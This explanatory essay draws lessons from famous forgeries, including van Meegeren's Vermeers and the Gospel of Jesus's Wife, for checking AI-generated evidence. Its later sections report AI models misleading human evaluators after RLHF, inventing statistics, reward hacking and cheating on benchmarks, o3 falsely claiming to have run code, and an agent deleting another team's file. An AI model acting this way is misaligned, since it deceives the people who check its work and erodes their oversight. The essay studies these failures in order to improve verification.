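# Verifying AI-generated evidence: lessons from forgeries that fooled experts

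## What a checker of evidence has to decide

A forgery is an object, document or dataset made or altered to pass for something it is not. People have forged paintings, fossils, diaries, charters, scripture and laboratory data, and specialists have examined many of these forgeries and accepted them, sometimes for decades. Historians, chemists and police have since worked out how a fair number of them passed examination and what exposed them.

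AI systems write scientific papers and mathematical proofs, produce images, run tests and report on their own conduct, often faster than people can check the results and sometimes at a level that few people can follow. Whoever must accept or reject such work is in roughly the position of a curator judging a newly found painting said to be a Vermeer. In both cases the item looks right, its maker may have had reasons to make it look right, and the person judging it did not see it made. The lessons of forgery are therefore useful here too, but how far they carry over is an open question, and the answer depends on the kind of check.

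### Terms

Most definitions of forgery depend on intent. The catalogue of Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, follows the Art & Architecture Thesaurus, a standard vocabulary for museums. The thesaurus separates forgeries from copies by the intention to deceive and counts an altered signature as forgery. The philosopher Sherri Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, borrows Michael Wreen's definition of a forgery as a thing that is not genuine but that someone represents as genuine in order to deceive. On this definition, the deception can be entirely in what someone says about the object, as when a painter works innocently and a dealer later supplies a false history.

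False attributions also arise without any lie. *Carrying on in Corot's name* (Muchnic, 2005) reports a magazine survey that named the French landscape painter Corot the most faked artist in the world. Students' copies, assistants' work and honest mistakes all add to the confusion over such artists, and Corot himself let some imitators sign his name. A museum that hangs a student's copy as a Corot makes the same error as one that hangs a swindler's copy. This error is called false acceptance, which means taking a forged or wrong item as genuine or correct. For AI, the term is more useful than "forgery" because it leaves open whether an AI system can intend anything. A proof with a hidden gap misleads whoever relies on it, whether or not the system that wrote it intended to mislead.

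The maker is the person or AI system that produced an item, and the checker is the person, body or AI system that must accept or reject it. Checkers of art have relied mainly on provenance and connoisseurship. The Saint Louis Art Museum's *Art Provenance Research* defines provenance as the documented history of an object's ownership and custody, including where it has been and how it changed hands. Connoisseurship is the skill of judging who made a work by how it looks, based on long familiarity with other works. Many connoisseurs have likened it to recognising handwriting, according to Apollo's *Connoisseurs*, and it takes an unusually strong visual memory.

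Connoisseurship needs exemplars, which are items that checkers accept as genuine and compare others against. A forged exemplar can lead checkers to misjudge other items. Irvin points out that while nobody suspected the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren, his own traits looked like Vermeer's, and that because he forged other Dutch painters too, those painters seemed to share features they never had. His next forgery would then have matched the accepted standard more closely.

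### AI as maker and AI as judge

AI-generated evidence, broadly defined, is anything an AI system produces that someone offers as a reason to believe a claim. It includes papers, proofs, images, test results and a system's reports of its own actions. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence*, a guide for American judges, separates acknowledged from unacknowledged evidence. Thomson Reuters gives accident reconstruction videos as an example of acknowledged evidence and fabricated receipts as an example of unacknowledged evidence. In practice, an item in the unacknowledged category is at first only alleged to be AI-generated. *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, also from the National Center for State Courts, describes one party offering the item and the other disputing its authenticity.

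The checker has to answer a different question for each of these categories. For the receipt, the checker has to decide whether it came from a shop's till or an AI system, which is a question of forgery in the old sense. Everybody knows where the reconstruction video came from, so the checker has to decide whether the cars really moved that way. Most AI-written papers and proofs belong with the video. The comparison with art works less well for them, because a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it, while a van Meegeren is worthless as a Vermeer however well he painted it. Forged scientific data are a closer comparison, because there too the checker wants to know whether a claim about the world is true.

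AI systems also check evidence. An AI judge grades answers, reviews papers or compares arguments, and an AI detector estimates whether an AI system made or altered an image or text. As with a human checker, the main question is how many bad items it lets through. But makers can get far more practice against an AI checker. A forger might show a curator one painting in a year, while a developer can run an AI maker against an AI judge many thousands of times and keep whatever passes. The maker can become good at passing this way even if nobody intends to deceive.

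### What a pass is worth

Passing a test is evidence that an item is genuine only to the extent that forgeries would fail the test. Suppose a checker receives 900 genuine items and 100 forgeries, and uses a test that passes 95% of the genuine items, or 855. If the test also passes 10% of the forgeries, 10 get through and make up about 1.2% of the items that pass. If forgers learn what the test looks for and 90% of the forgeries pass, 90 get through and make up about 9.5%.

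So the checker started with 10% forgeries and, after testing everything, still has 9.5%. The test passes 95% of genuine items in both cases, so anyone who tried it only on genuine items would think it as good as ever.

The likelihood ratio puts this into one number. It is how much more often genuine items than forged ones give a particular test result. For a pass, the ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, before makers learn the test and 95/90, or about 1.06, afterwards. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it:

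- before makers learn the test, 9 to 1 in favour of genuine becomes 85.5 to 1;
- afterwards, 9 to 1 becomes 9.5 to 1.

A failed check remains more informative than a passed one. Forgeries fail 18 times as often as genuine items at first (90% against 5%), and they still fail twice as often later (10% against 5%).

A high ratio does not by itself make an item likely to be genuine. If nineteen items in twenty were forgeries, the sharper version of the test, with a ratio of 9.5, would still pass two forgeries for every genuine item. Assuming that a high ratio makes an item likely to be genuine is known in court as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, asks experts to state in their reports that strong support for one account over another does not make that account the likelier one. The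 starting share of forgeries matters as much as the quality of the test. In the worked example, makers learning the test does the same damage as a rise in forgeries from one item in ten to one in two would have done.

According to the same guidance, experts should estimate, before examining anything, how probable each possible finding would be under each account. If the ratio of these probabilities is near one for every possible finding, the method may be unable to address the issue, and they should tell the client. Before running a benchmark on an AI model, a tester could do the same by writing down how often a model that had merely learned the benchmark would pass it.

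The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo is among the critics of likelihood ratios. In *Severe Testing* (2026), she argues that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it false if it were false. She gives two reasons why a likelihood ratio can be high even when no such test has taken place.

First, a ratio compares a claim only with the rival someone thought to name. In an example that Mayo takes from her opponents, a single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite margin, yet nearly every other percentage remains possible. Similarly, old canvas rules out a forger who bought new canvas, but not one who scraped down an old picture. The ratio of 9.5 in the worked example is for makers who do not know the test. A checker who still uses it after makers have learned the test is comparing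 the item with the wrong rival.

Mayo's other reason is selection. On the view she opposes, evidence is equally strong whether someone fixed a hypothesis in advance or searched for one that fitted. In forgery, selection matters when the forger gets several tries. If each version has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, and the forger can test twenty in private, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A defender of likelihood ratios can reply that the checker should compute the ratio for what the forger actually did, including the private attempts. That seems right, but it helps only a checker who knows about those attempts. AI systems can produce twenty versions in minutes, and the checker often sees only one.

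Scientific analysis can often show that an object is fake, but passing a test only removes reasons for doubt, Cycleback writes in *When the Experts Got It Wrong*. The Forensic Science Regulator makes a similar distinction between "I found none of the material", which is a fact, and "None of the material was present", which may not be.

### The main cases

The ten cases below span about twelve centuries. "Exposed" gives the date when checkers or the maker made the falsity public, or the span over which the evidence came out.

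| Item | Appeared | Exposed | What it first passed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation of Constantine, a supposed imperial grant to the popes | 8th century | 1440 | Reading by medieval church lawyers | Latin of the wrong period, mentions of later offices and disputes, no early record |
| Piltdown Man, a supposed fossil ancestor of humans | 1912 | 1953 | Examination by leading British anatomists and geologists | Fluorine dating, then signs of filing and staining on the original bones |
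| *Supper at Emmaus*, a supposed Vermeer | 1937 | 1945 | The eye of a leading Vermeer specialist | The forger's confession, which paint chemistry later supported |
| Hitler Diaries | 1983 | 1983, within weeks | Handwriting comparison and historians' opinions | Post-war materials in the paper and bindings |
| Mark Hofmann's Mormon and early American documents | 1980–85 | 1985–87 | Examination by historians, dealers and laboratories | A murder investigation, then cracks in the ink under a microscope |
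| Knoedler gallery's Abstract Expressionist paintings | 1994–2008 | 2011–13 | Viewing by the gallery and outside specialists | Pigments too recent for the artists, then the supplier's guilty plea |
| Jan Hendrik Schön's physics data | 1998–2002 | 2002 | Peer review at leading journals | Identical curves in graphs of different experiments |
| The New York Galileo, a printed book with supposed drawings by Galileo | 2005 | 2012 | Inspection by scholars and laboratory study of paper and ink | Comparison with genuine copies, then traces of modern printing plates |
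| Gospel of Jesus's Wife, a papyrus fragment | 2012 | 2012–16 | Inspection by papyrus specialists, later carbon dating and ink tests | A typing error shared with a modern online edition, then the owner's history |
| MIT student's paper on AI and materials discovery | 2024 | 2025 | Reading by prominent economists | An outside scientist's doubts, then an internal MIT review |

There is less public evidence for the last row than for the others. MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data but, citing privacy law, did not publish its review's findings.

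People have exposed forgeries with very different tools. Lorenzo Valla had only language and history to work with when he exposed the Donation, according to EBSCO's reference article, while *The Elimination of Piltdown Man* describes a chemical test followed by a fresh look at the original bones. Exposing a forgery also does not settle who made it. More than sixty years after the Piltdown exposure, De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues (2016) were still working on that question in *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created ‘Piltdown man’*.

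### The forgeries nobody has found

Every forgery in the table was eventually exposed. Muchnic quotes Theodore Rousseau, a curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, as observing that people can talk only about the bad forgeries, because "the good ones are still hanging on the walls". Because of this selection problem, we can learn from the record how some forgeries came to light, but not what share of them did. Forty exposed fakes might be forty out of fifty or forty out of four thousand. Thomas Hoving, a former director of the same museum, estimated that forgeries of various kinds make up as much as 40% of the art market. Others find that figure absurdly high, and nobody has the data to settle it.

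Selection can also make it look as if forgeries are now exposed faster than they used to be. In the table, the Donation lasted for centuries and the recent cases lasted years or months, but a forgery from 2015 that will take forty years to expose cannot be in the table yet. The methods of exposure have a similar bias, because people judge a technique by the fakes it caught, while the fakes it missed stay in the collection as genuine works, perhaps as exemplars.

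Experts also sometimes mistake genuine objects for forgeries. In the 1940s, British Museum examiners decided that a bronze head from Ife, in Nigeria, was a modern cast, and metal analysis reversed that finding only in 2010.

An expert's years of casework do not solve this problem, because in most past cases nobody ever learned the true answer. The Forensic Science Regulator lists unknown ground truth among the limitations of such experience. It recommends testing experts on cases where only the organisers know the answer, if possible without the experts knowing that they are being tested. Museums can seldom arrange this, because convincing forgeries are slow and expensive to make. Tests with AI-generated evidence are much cheaper to run. A tester can plant errors in a thousand proofs or reports and count how many a checker accepts. This measures the checker's rate of false acceptance, but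 only for the kinds of error that the tester thought to plant.

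## Asking what the maker was rewarded for

Before examining an item, a checker can ask what its maker stood to gain and whose approval they needed to get it. A maker who knew what that person hoped to see and which tests they would run could produce a forgery that met those hopes and passed those tests. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren did this with his forged Vermeers. His confession and later laboratory work show which checks he prepared for and which he neglected.

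### The missing Vermeers

The art world had almost forgotten Johannes Vermeer by the eighteenth century, and critics rediscovered him only in the 1860s. *Das System Han van Meegerens* (Keazor, 2014) describes the wave of attributions that followed. An 1866 catalogue listed more than 70 works, about twice as many as scholars accept today. Specialists still hoped to find more Vermeers in the 1930s, and prices were rising.

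Most of the known Vermeers were quiet domestic scenes, but one early picture showed Christ in the house of Martha and Mary, and another showed the goddess Diana with her companions. Scholars wondered whether Vermeer had painted more religious works, since lost, and whether he had studied in Italy. Abraham Bredius, the leading authority on Vermeer, believed that Italian painting had influenced him, according to Essential Vermeer, a website about the artist.

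Van Meegeren probably had some evidence of what Bredius would accept. In 1932 Bredius had welcomed another newly found "Vermeer", a painting of a lady and gentleman at a spinet. Kunstveiling's auction text *Han van Meegeren* calls van Meegeren the painting's very likely maker. Van Meegeren then painted four practice pieces in the styles of Vermeer, Frans Hals and Gerard ter Borch, but did not sell them. Two were Vermeer interiors of the familiar type, which any buyer could have compared with genuine ones in museums, but there were hardly any religious Vermeers to compare a new one with.

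So he painted a *Supper at Emmaus*, the biblical scene in which the risen Christ eats with two disciples, basing the composition on Caravaggio's versions in Milan and London. Keazor points out that the picture seemed to settle both open questions by showing that Vermeer had painted more religious works and had been to Italy. In 1937 a lawyer who claimed to represent a Dutch family estate showed it to Bredius, who was 83. Bredius announced it in the *Burlington Magazine* as "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". He mentioned the signature and the dots of light on the bread, but said he did not need them to be convinced.

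The people who checked the painting also had something to gain. Dirk Hannema, director of Museum Boijmans in Rotterdam, bought it for 520,000 guilders ahead of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, according to CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*, a museum press release. Bredius contributed money to the purchase.

### Preparing for the known tests

Oil paint takes about fifty years to harden fully, and examiners used this to identify new paintings. According to Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren*, an exhibition text from an American museum, they rubbed the surface with a swab and a little alcohol and tried to push in a heated needle. If paint came off on the swab, or the needle went in easily, the painting was recent.

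Van Meegeren spent four years developing a paint that would pass. Essential Vermeer and the University of Bristol's *The Hans Van Meegeren Forgeries* describe the method:

1. He bought a real seventeenth-century painting and scrubbed off most of the picture with pumice and water, taking care to keep the network of cracks.
2. He ground his pigments in oil of lilac and mixed them with Bakelite, an early plastic, dissolved in benzene or turpentine.
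3. He painted the new picture and baked it for several hours at over 100°C, which hardened the resin.

The surface then resisted both alcohol and a needle. Bakelite had been on the market since 1909, so a chemist could have known about it, but Keazor notes that nobody looked for it because they didn't suspect it.

Van Meegeren spent seven months on the *Emmaus*. He painted the later "Vermeers" faster and with less care, in a style that drifted towards his own, and they sold for more. Essential Vermeer gives about 1.27 million guilders for a *Blessing of Jacob* and 1.6 million for a *Last Supper*. Keazor offers several reasons why buyers still accepted them. Buyers compared the new pictures with the *Emmaus*, also a van Meegeren forgery, instead of with real Vermeers. The war also pressed them to decide quickly, before a national treasure left the country or burned. CODART reports that Willy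 Auping, a curator at another Dutch museum, thought one of the late pictures absurdly bad, but wrote this in a diary.

Van Meegeren was rewarded for selling his forgeries, so they had to resemble Vermeer's work only closely enough to sell. Once buyers became less demanding, his forgeries became less like Vermeer's paintings.

### Confession and investigation

In May 1945 an Allied officer found *Christ and the Adulteress*, another supposed Vermeer, in the collection of the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and traced it to van Meegeren. He had sold it through a middleman to a German banker, who sold it on to Göring. Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for collaboration, which could carry the death penalty. In June he said he had painted it himself, along with five other "Vermeers" and two "Pieter de Hoochs".

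Specialists did not believe him at first, so he painted one more "Vermeer" under guard. The court also appointed an international committee under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans. The main results come from the University of Bristol account and from RKD Studies' *Forgeries of Vermeer paintings*:

- All the paints contained traces of the resin.
- Two of the paintings contained cobalt blue, an artificial pigment that nobody made before the nineteenth century.
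- The surfaces had many more cracks than the X-rays showed, whereas in genuine old paintings the two patterns correspond.
- A strip of canvas that van Meegeren had cut from the *Emmaus* and kept matched the painting.

The investigators knew to look for the resin and the strip because van Meegeren had told them what he had done. To find the mismatch in the cracks, they needed only an X-ray and a reason to take one. Even after the court convicted van Meegeren of forgery in 1947, Hannema kept defending the *Emmaus* as a Vermeer until he died in 1984.

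For decades, people also believed that van Meegeren had used only pigments from Vermeer's time in the *Emmaus*. According to CODART, research that the Rotterdam museum published in 2011 found pigments in it that did not exist until the nineteenth century. Chemistry could therefore in principle have detected his mistake, though perhaps not the chemistry of 1937. By 2011, others had already confirmed that the picture was modern using lead-210 dating, which measures radioactivity in the paint.

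Van Meegeren's best countermeasure, Bakelite, later helped identify his work. In 2009 scientists examined a copy of Dirck van Baburen's *The Procuress* thought to be by him and were surprised to find no modern pigments. Further analysis found Bakelite, and because van Meegeren is the only forger known to have used it, Winterthur treats the attribution as settled.

### What the fit with the theory was worth

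The *Emmaus* was welcome because it supported what Bredius and others already thought about Vermeer and Italy. How much should that have counted in its favour? The likelihood ratio gives a rough answer, with invented numbers. Suppose that half of all forgers who knew the theory would paint something to suit it. Then:

- if every lost Vermeer was a religious picture with Italian influence, the fit favours a genuine picture by only 2 to 1 (100% against 50%);
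- if one lost Vermeer in ten was of that kind, the fit favours a forgery by 5 to 1 (50% against 10%).

The fit was weak evidence even under the most generous assumption about the theory, and under a more modest assumption it was a reason for suspicion.

A checker can still accept a find that confirms a theory. Good theories predict real finds, and someone who rejected every such find could never learn that a theory was right. But the support has to come from features that the maker had no reason, or no means, to get right. In the *Emmaus*, these included the X-ray pattern and some of the pigments.

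### How training on approval produces the same fit

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

When a model cannot answer a question correctly, some of its wrong answers will be clumsy and others persuasive. If raters approve 30% of the clumsy answers and 50% of the persuasive ones, training makes the persuasive ones more common. This requires no intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever answers the raters approve.

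*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people as checkers. The study used two tasks and models with about seven billion parameters each, which are small and old by current standards.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version using a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two answers. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether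 an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

After training, people approved the models' work more often, but it was hardly more often correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
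| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it by assuming that evaluators approved every correct answer. After training, they approved 47.9% of wrong programs, so under this assumption they would approve correct programs 100/47.9, or about 2.1, times as often as wrong ones. The real ratios were lower because evaluators rejected some correct answers. These figures cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which were probably harder than average.

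The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. This suggests that the original reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

The trained models had adapted to the evaluators' habits, much as van Meegeren had adapted to the needle. Each evaluator wrote three to five tests, and the models' wrong programs often passed all of them, although the models had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%.

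In the reading task, models invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but RLHF made the fabrications more convincing. One trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

One objection to these results is that the programming reward almost guaranteed them. The models earned it by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, so training rewarded programs that handled easy cases even if they failed on others. Wen and colleagues reply that they modeled the reward on their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward also agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). The objection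 is weaker for the reading task, where one of the rewards came from a widely used source of human votes.

A bigger limitation is that the evaluators did little better than guessing even before RLHF. They were wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two options, where guessing gives an error rate of 50%. The experiment therefore tested people working near the limit of their ability. Experts with a day to spend might do much better, but Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators of different ability.

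### Passing the check without doing the task

Studies from 2026 test much stronger models for reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's checks while defeating its purpose. They mostly use automatic checks instead of human raters. They do not repeat the comparison of human judgement before and after a model's training, so they support the general mechanism more than Wen and colleagues' error rates.

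Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to other methods. An earlier audit of a similar benchmark by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs.

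What agents learn about which work gets accepted also affects whether they cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so asking what the maker was rewarded for would miss part of the problem.

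Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident.

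These differences change how likely a passed item is to be honest. In the worked example, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If models cheat in ordinary work as often as they did for Gray Swan, the odds that a passed item is honest are over 1,000 to 1 for a model that cheats 0.8% of the time, but about 5.6 to 1 for one that cheats 62.8% of the time. Roughly 15% of what passes from the second model still comes from cheating.

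That supposition is shaky, though, because twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to AI systems, and Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than false evidence. In one example Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which is a serious fault but didn't involve inventing anything.

Counts of cheating also need checking. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to find cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable for finding cheating. Efroni builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This makes the count dependable for the planted shortcuts, but a model may find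 others.

### Error, habit or deception

Models can also give false evidence about their own conduct. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when users questioned it. A person who did this would almost certainly be lying, but there are other possible explanations for o3's behavior. Transluce pointed out that the model could not see its reasoning from earlier turns. When users asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record to consult and may have produced the sort of account a person would give.

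Reward does not explain every such claim either. One user said o3 claimed to have spent a weekend on documents it had read in 36 seconds. Raters would have no obvious reason to prefer that claim. Imitation seems a better explanation, since people who write about reading a pile of documents often say it took them days.

Halstead and Westover similarly point out that when a model answers without visible reasoning, a false claim might come from a simple error, a tendency to please the user, or deliberate deception, and the answer alone may not show which. They argue that visible reasoning often does show which, and that it frequently reveals intentional deception. In one of their tests, they asked OpenAI's o3-mini to work through a factoring program by hand without skipping a step, and then to state whether it had skipped any. The number was a prime above six million, so doing every step required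 about 2,500 trial divisions. A model could easily give the right answer without doing them, in which case only its account of the work would be false.

Whether an error was planted or became persuasive through selection often matters little to someone deciding whether to rely on the result. It matters more for predicting what the same model will do next and for choosing a detector. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model. A detector built to find planted deception may therefore miss errors that became persuasive through selection.

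### Where the comparison with a forger fails

Investigators of a suspected forger can look for a motive, and van Meegeren had two. He resented the critics who had ignored his own paintings, and at first planned to embarrass them by revealing the hoax. Then the *Emmaus* sold for a fortune, which gave him a reason to keep quiet. An AI system can produce a misleading result without a grudge or a need for money, so the absence of such motives is little reason to trust the result. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) acknowledges that a model can pursue the wrong objective while its output looks correct.

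AI models also produce far more work than a forger can. Essential Vermeer lists 18 known forgeries by van Meegeren, made over about two decades. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a company that runs 100,000 AI tasks would get about 800 cheated ones. But volume also helps the checker. Nobody could have asked van Meegeren to paint the *Emmaus* again under different incentives, but a tester can give a model the same task a thousand times, change only what it is told about how its work will be judged, and count how often it cheats.

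An AI system's rewards are also easier to establish than a forger's aims, at least for its developer. Bredius could only have guessed at what van Meegeren wanted. The reward in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment was a written rule, "pass the two simplest tests", and anyone who read it could have predicted which programs would look better than they were. An outside checker can ask a developer which tests and graders the model trained against, and whether the evidence includes anything those tests and graders did not score.

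## Tracing where the evidence came from

Van Meegeren could prepare a painting for the alcohol and needle tests because he knew examiners would use them. Faking an object's history is harder, because a centuries-old object has usually had several owners, and some of them will have left records that a forger cannot reach. Looking for those records gives checkers a good chance of catching a forgery, but they often read only the papers that came with the object, which a forger can also write.

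### The Gospel of Jesus's Wife

On 18 September 2012, Karen King, a historian of early Christianity at Harvard, told a congress in Rome about a papyrus fragment the size of a business card. It was written in Coptic, the last form of the ancient Egyptian language, and included the words "Jesus said to them, 'My wife...'" Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Scholar Announces Existence of a New Early Christian Gospel from Egypt* (2012) presented the fragment as the first evidence that some early Christians believed Jesus had married, though King did not argue that he had.

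The fragment's owner had asked King not to name him. He gave her copies of three documents:

- a 1999 contract for six papyri, which he said he had bought from a German businessman, Hans-Ulrich Laukamp;
- a 1982 letter to Laukamp from the Berlin Egyptologist Peter Munro, saying that a colleague had identified one of the papyri as part of the Gospel of John;
- an unsigned note saying that the colleague thought another of them might be evidence that Jesus had married.

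Laukamp, Munro and the colleague were all dead by the time the owner approached King.

Other scholars soon doubted the text. Andrew Bernhard argued that a forger had assembled it from an online translation of another Coptic work, the Gospel of Thomas, and had copied a typing error. According to Crux's *The case of the Gospel of Jesus’s Wife still isn’t closed* (2015), King replied that ancient writers often borrowed from earlier texts, and that "my wife" did not come from Thomas. She had also found some of the same oddities in other ancient manuscripts.

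King's article was due to appear in January 2013 but came out in the Harvard Theological Review in April 2014, alongside laboratory reports. One radiocarbon test gave a date in the fourth or third century BC, before Christianity existed, which the researchers attributed to contamination. A second test, by Noreen Tuross of Harvard, dated the papyrus to between AD 659 and 869. The Forward's *‘Wife of Jesus’ Papyrus Fragment Deemed Real* reports that a Columbia University team studied the ink with micro-Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by how they scatter laser light. The ink had none of the characteristics of modern ink and resembled the ink on the owner's fragment of the Gospel of John.

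King had first proposed that the fragment came from a fourth-century manuscript. Evangelical Textual Criticism (2014), a blog by biblical scholars, noted that the new dates ruled this out. She now suggested that it was a later copy of an older text. "All of the evidence points to it being ancient," she told reporters, according to National Geographic.

But the tests could not show when someone wrote on the papyrus. Radiocarbon dating estimates when the papyrus plant died, and a forger can buy a blank scrap of ancient papyrus or cut one from the margin of a damaged page. The ink was made from soot (lampblack), which people can still make and mix with gum and water. Harvard Magazine's *Papyrus and lampblack from the Gospel of Jesus's Wife appear ancient* notes that the Egyptologist Leo Depuydt had raised the possibility of such a forgery before the results came in.

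Anyone who knew enough Coptic to attempt the text would probably also have known to use old papyrus and soot-based ink. If 80% of such forgers did so, passing the tests on both materials would favour a genuine text over a forgery by at most 1.25 to 1 (100% against 80%).

### The companion fragment

The same issue of the journal included photographs of the John fragment. Within weeks Christian Askeland, a specialist in Coptic manuscripts, recognised that its text followed every second line of a 1924 printed edition of a different manuscript of John, with the same line breaks. It was also in a dialect that had apparently died out before the papyrus grew. Bible History Daily credits Askeland with showing that the John fragment was forged, and says that nearly all scholars apart from King then concluded that the other fragment was fake too.

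While the John fragment seemed genuine, and The Forward had called it "undisputed", its similar ink counted in favour of the Jesus's Wife fragment. Once Askeland had shown that the John fragment was forged, the similar ink and handwriting suggested that one modern person had written both. The laboratory had measured the ink correctly, but the fragment it used for comparison came from the same owner as the one being tested.

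### Finding the owner

People who had known Laukamp told the journalist Owen Jarus that he had no interest in antiquities. In 2015 Jarus came to suspect that the owner was Walter Fritz, a German living in Florida.

Sabar (2012) covered King's announcement for Smithsonian magazine in *The Inside Story of a Controversial New Text About Jesus*. Four years later, he published in The Atlantic what he had learned from interviews and public records in Germany and Florida. Fritz had studied Egyptology in Berlin, where Munro taught, and later became Laukamp's business partner. Fritz had also registered a website address naming the "gospel of Jesus' wife" about three weeks before King's announcement.

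Fritz first denied owning the papyrus and then admitted it. He denied forging it, and no court has decided who did. Evangelical Textual Criticism's *The Owner of the Gospel of Jesus’ Wife Unveiled* (2016) quotes Sabar's remark that Fritz had at first claimed to have no stake in the papyrus's message. The historian DeConick, in *More on the Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, concluded from Sabar's article that the letter authenticating the papyrus was a forgery. King said the new information tipped the balance towards the fragment being a forgery.

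King had the ownership papers before she had any laboratory results. Checking the papers required telephoning Laukamp's relatives and looking for other letters by Munro. This would have cost far less than the laboratory work and could have begun before the announcement.

### Histories made to order

The German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi and his wife Helene sold fake works by early twentieth-century artists, including Max Ernst and Heinrich Campendonk. They said many of the works came from Helene's grandfather, who had supposedly bought them from the Jewish dealer Alfred Flechtheim and hidden them from the Nazis. Flechtheim was a real dealer whom the Nazis had driven out of Germany, so the story explained why nobody had seen the pictures and why there were so few papers.

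To support their story about where the paintings came from, Helene dressed up as her own grandmother and posed in front of several forgeries. Wolfgang photographed her and printed the picture on old paper. The couple also stuck labels from a "Flechtheim collection" on the backs of paintings. Ralph Jentsch, an expert on the dealer Flechtheim, recognised the labels as fakes because Flechtheim had never used any like them. A laboratory had meanwhile found a modern white pigment in one of the Campendonks, and a court in Cologne convicted the couple in 2011.

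A buyer with both the photograph and a label might have counted them as two pieces of evidence, but the same two people had made both. Beltracchi also painted pictures to fit titles that survived in old catalogues without an illustration. These catalogues were genuine, and a buyer could find them independently, but they showed only that a picture with that title had once existed.

At the Knoedler gallery in New York, the account of where a group of paintings came from changed after investigators rejected it. From 1994 the dealer Glafira Rosales brought the gallery paintings supposedly by Jackson Pollock, Mark Rothko and others. She said they belonged to the heir of an anonymous collector, known at the gallery as "Mr. X". In one version, the painter Alfonso Ossorio had helped the collector buy directly from the artists. In 2003 the International Foundation for Art Research, which investigates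 attributions, declined to accept one of the Pollocks and found the Ossorio story not credible. David Herbert, a dealer who had died in 1995, then replaced Ossorio as the go-between in the account. Knoedler refunded the buyer of that Pollock but went on selling paintings from Rosales for years. Rosales pleaded guilty in 2013. Ann Freedman, who ran the gallery for most of that time, has always said she believed the works were genuine, and prosecutors never charged her.

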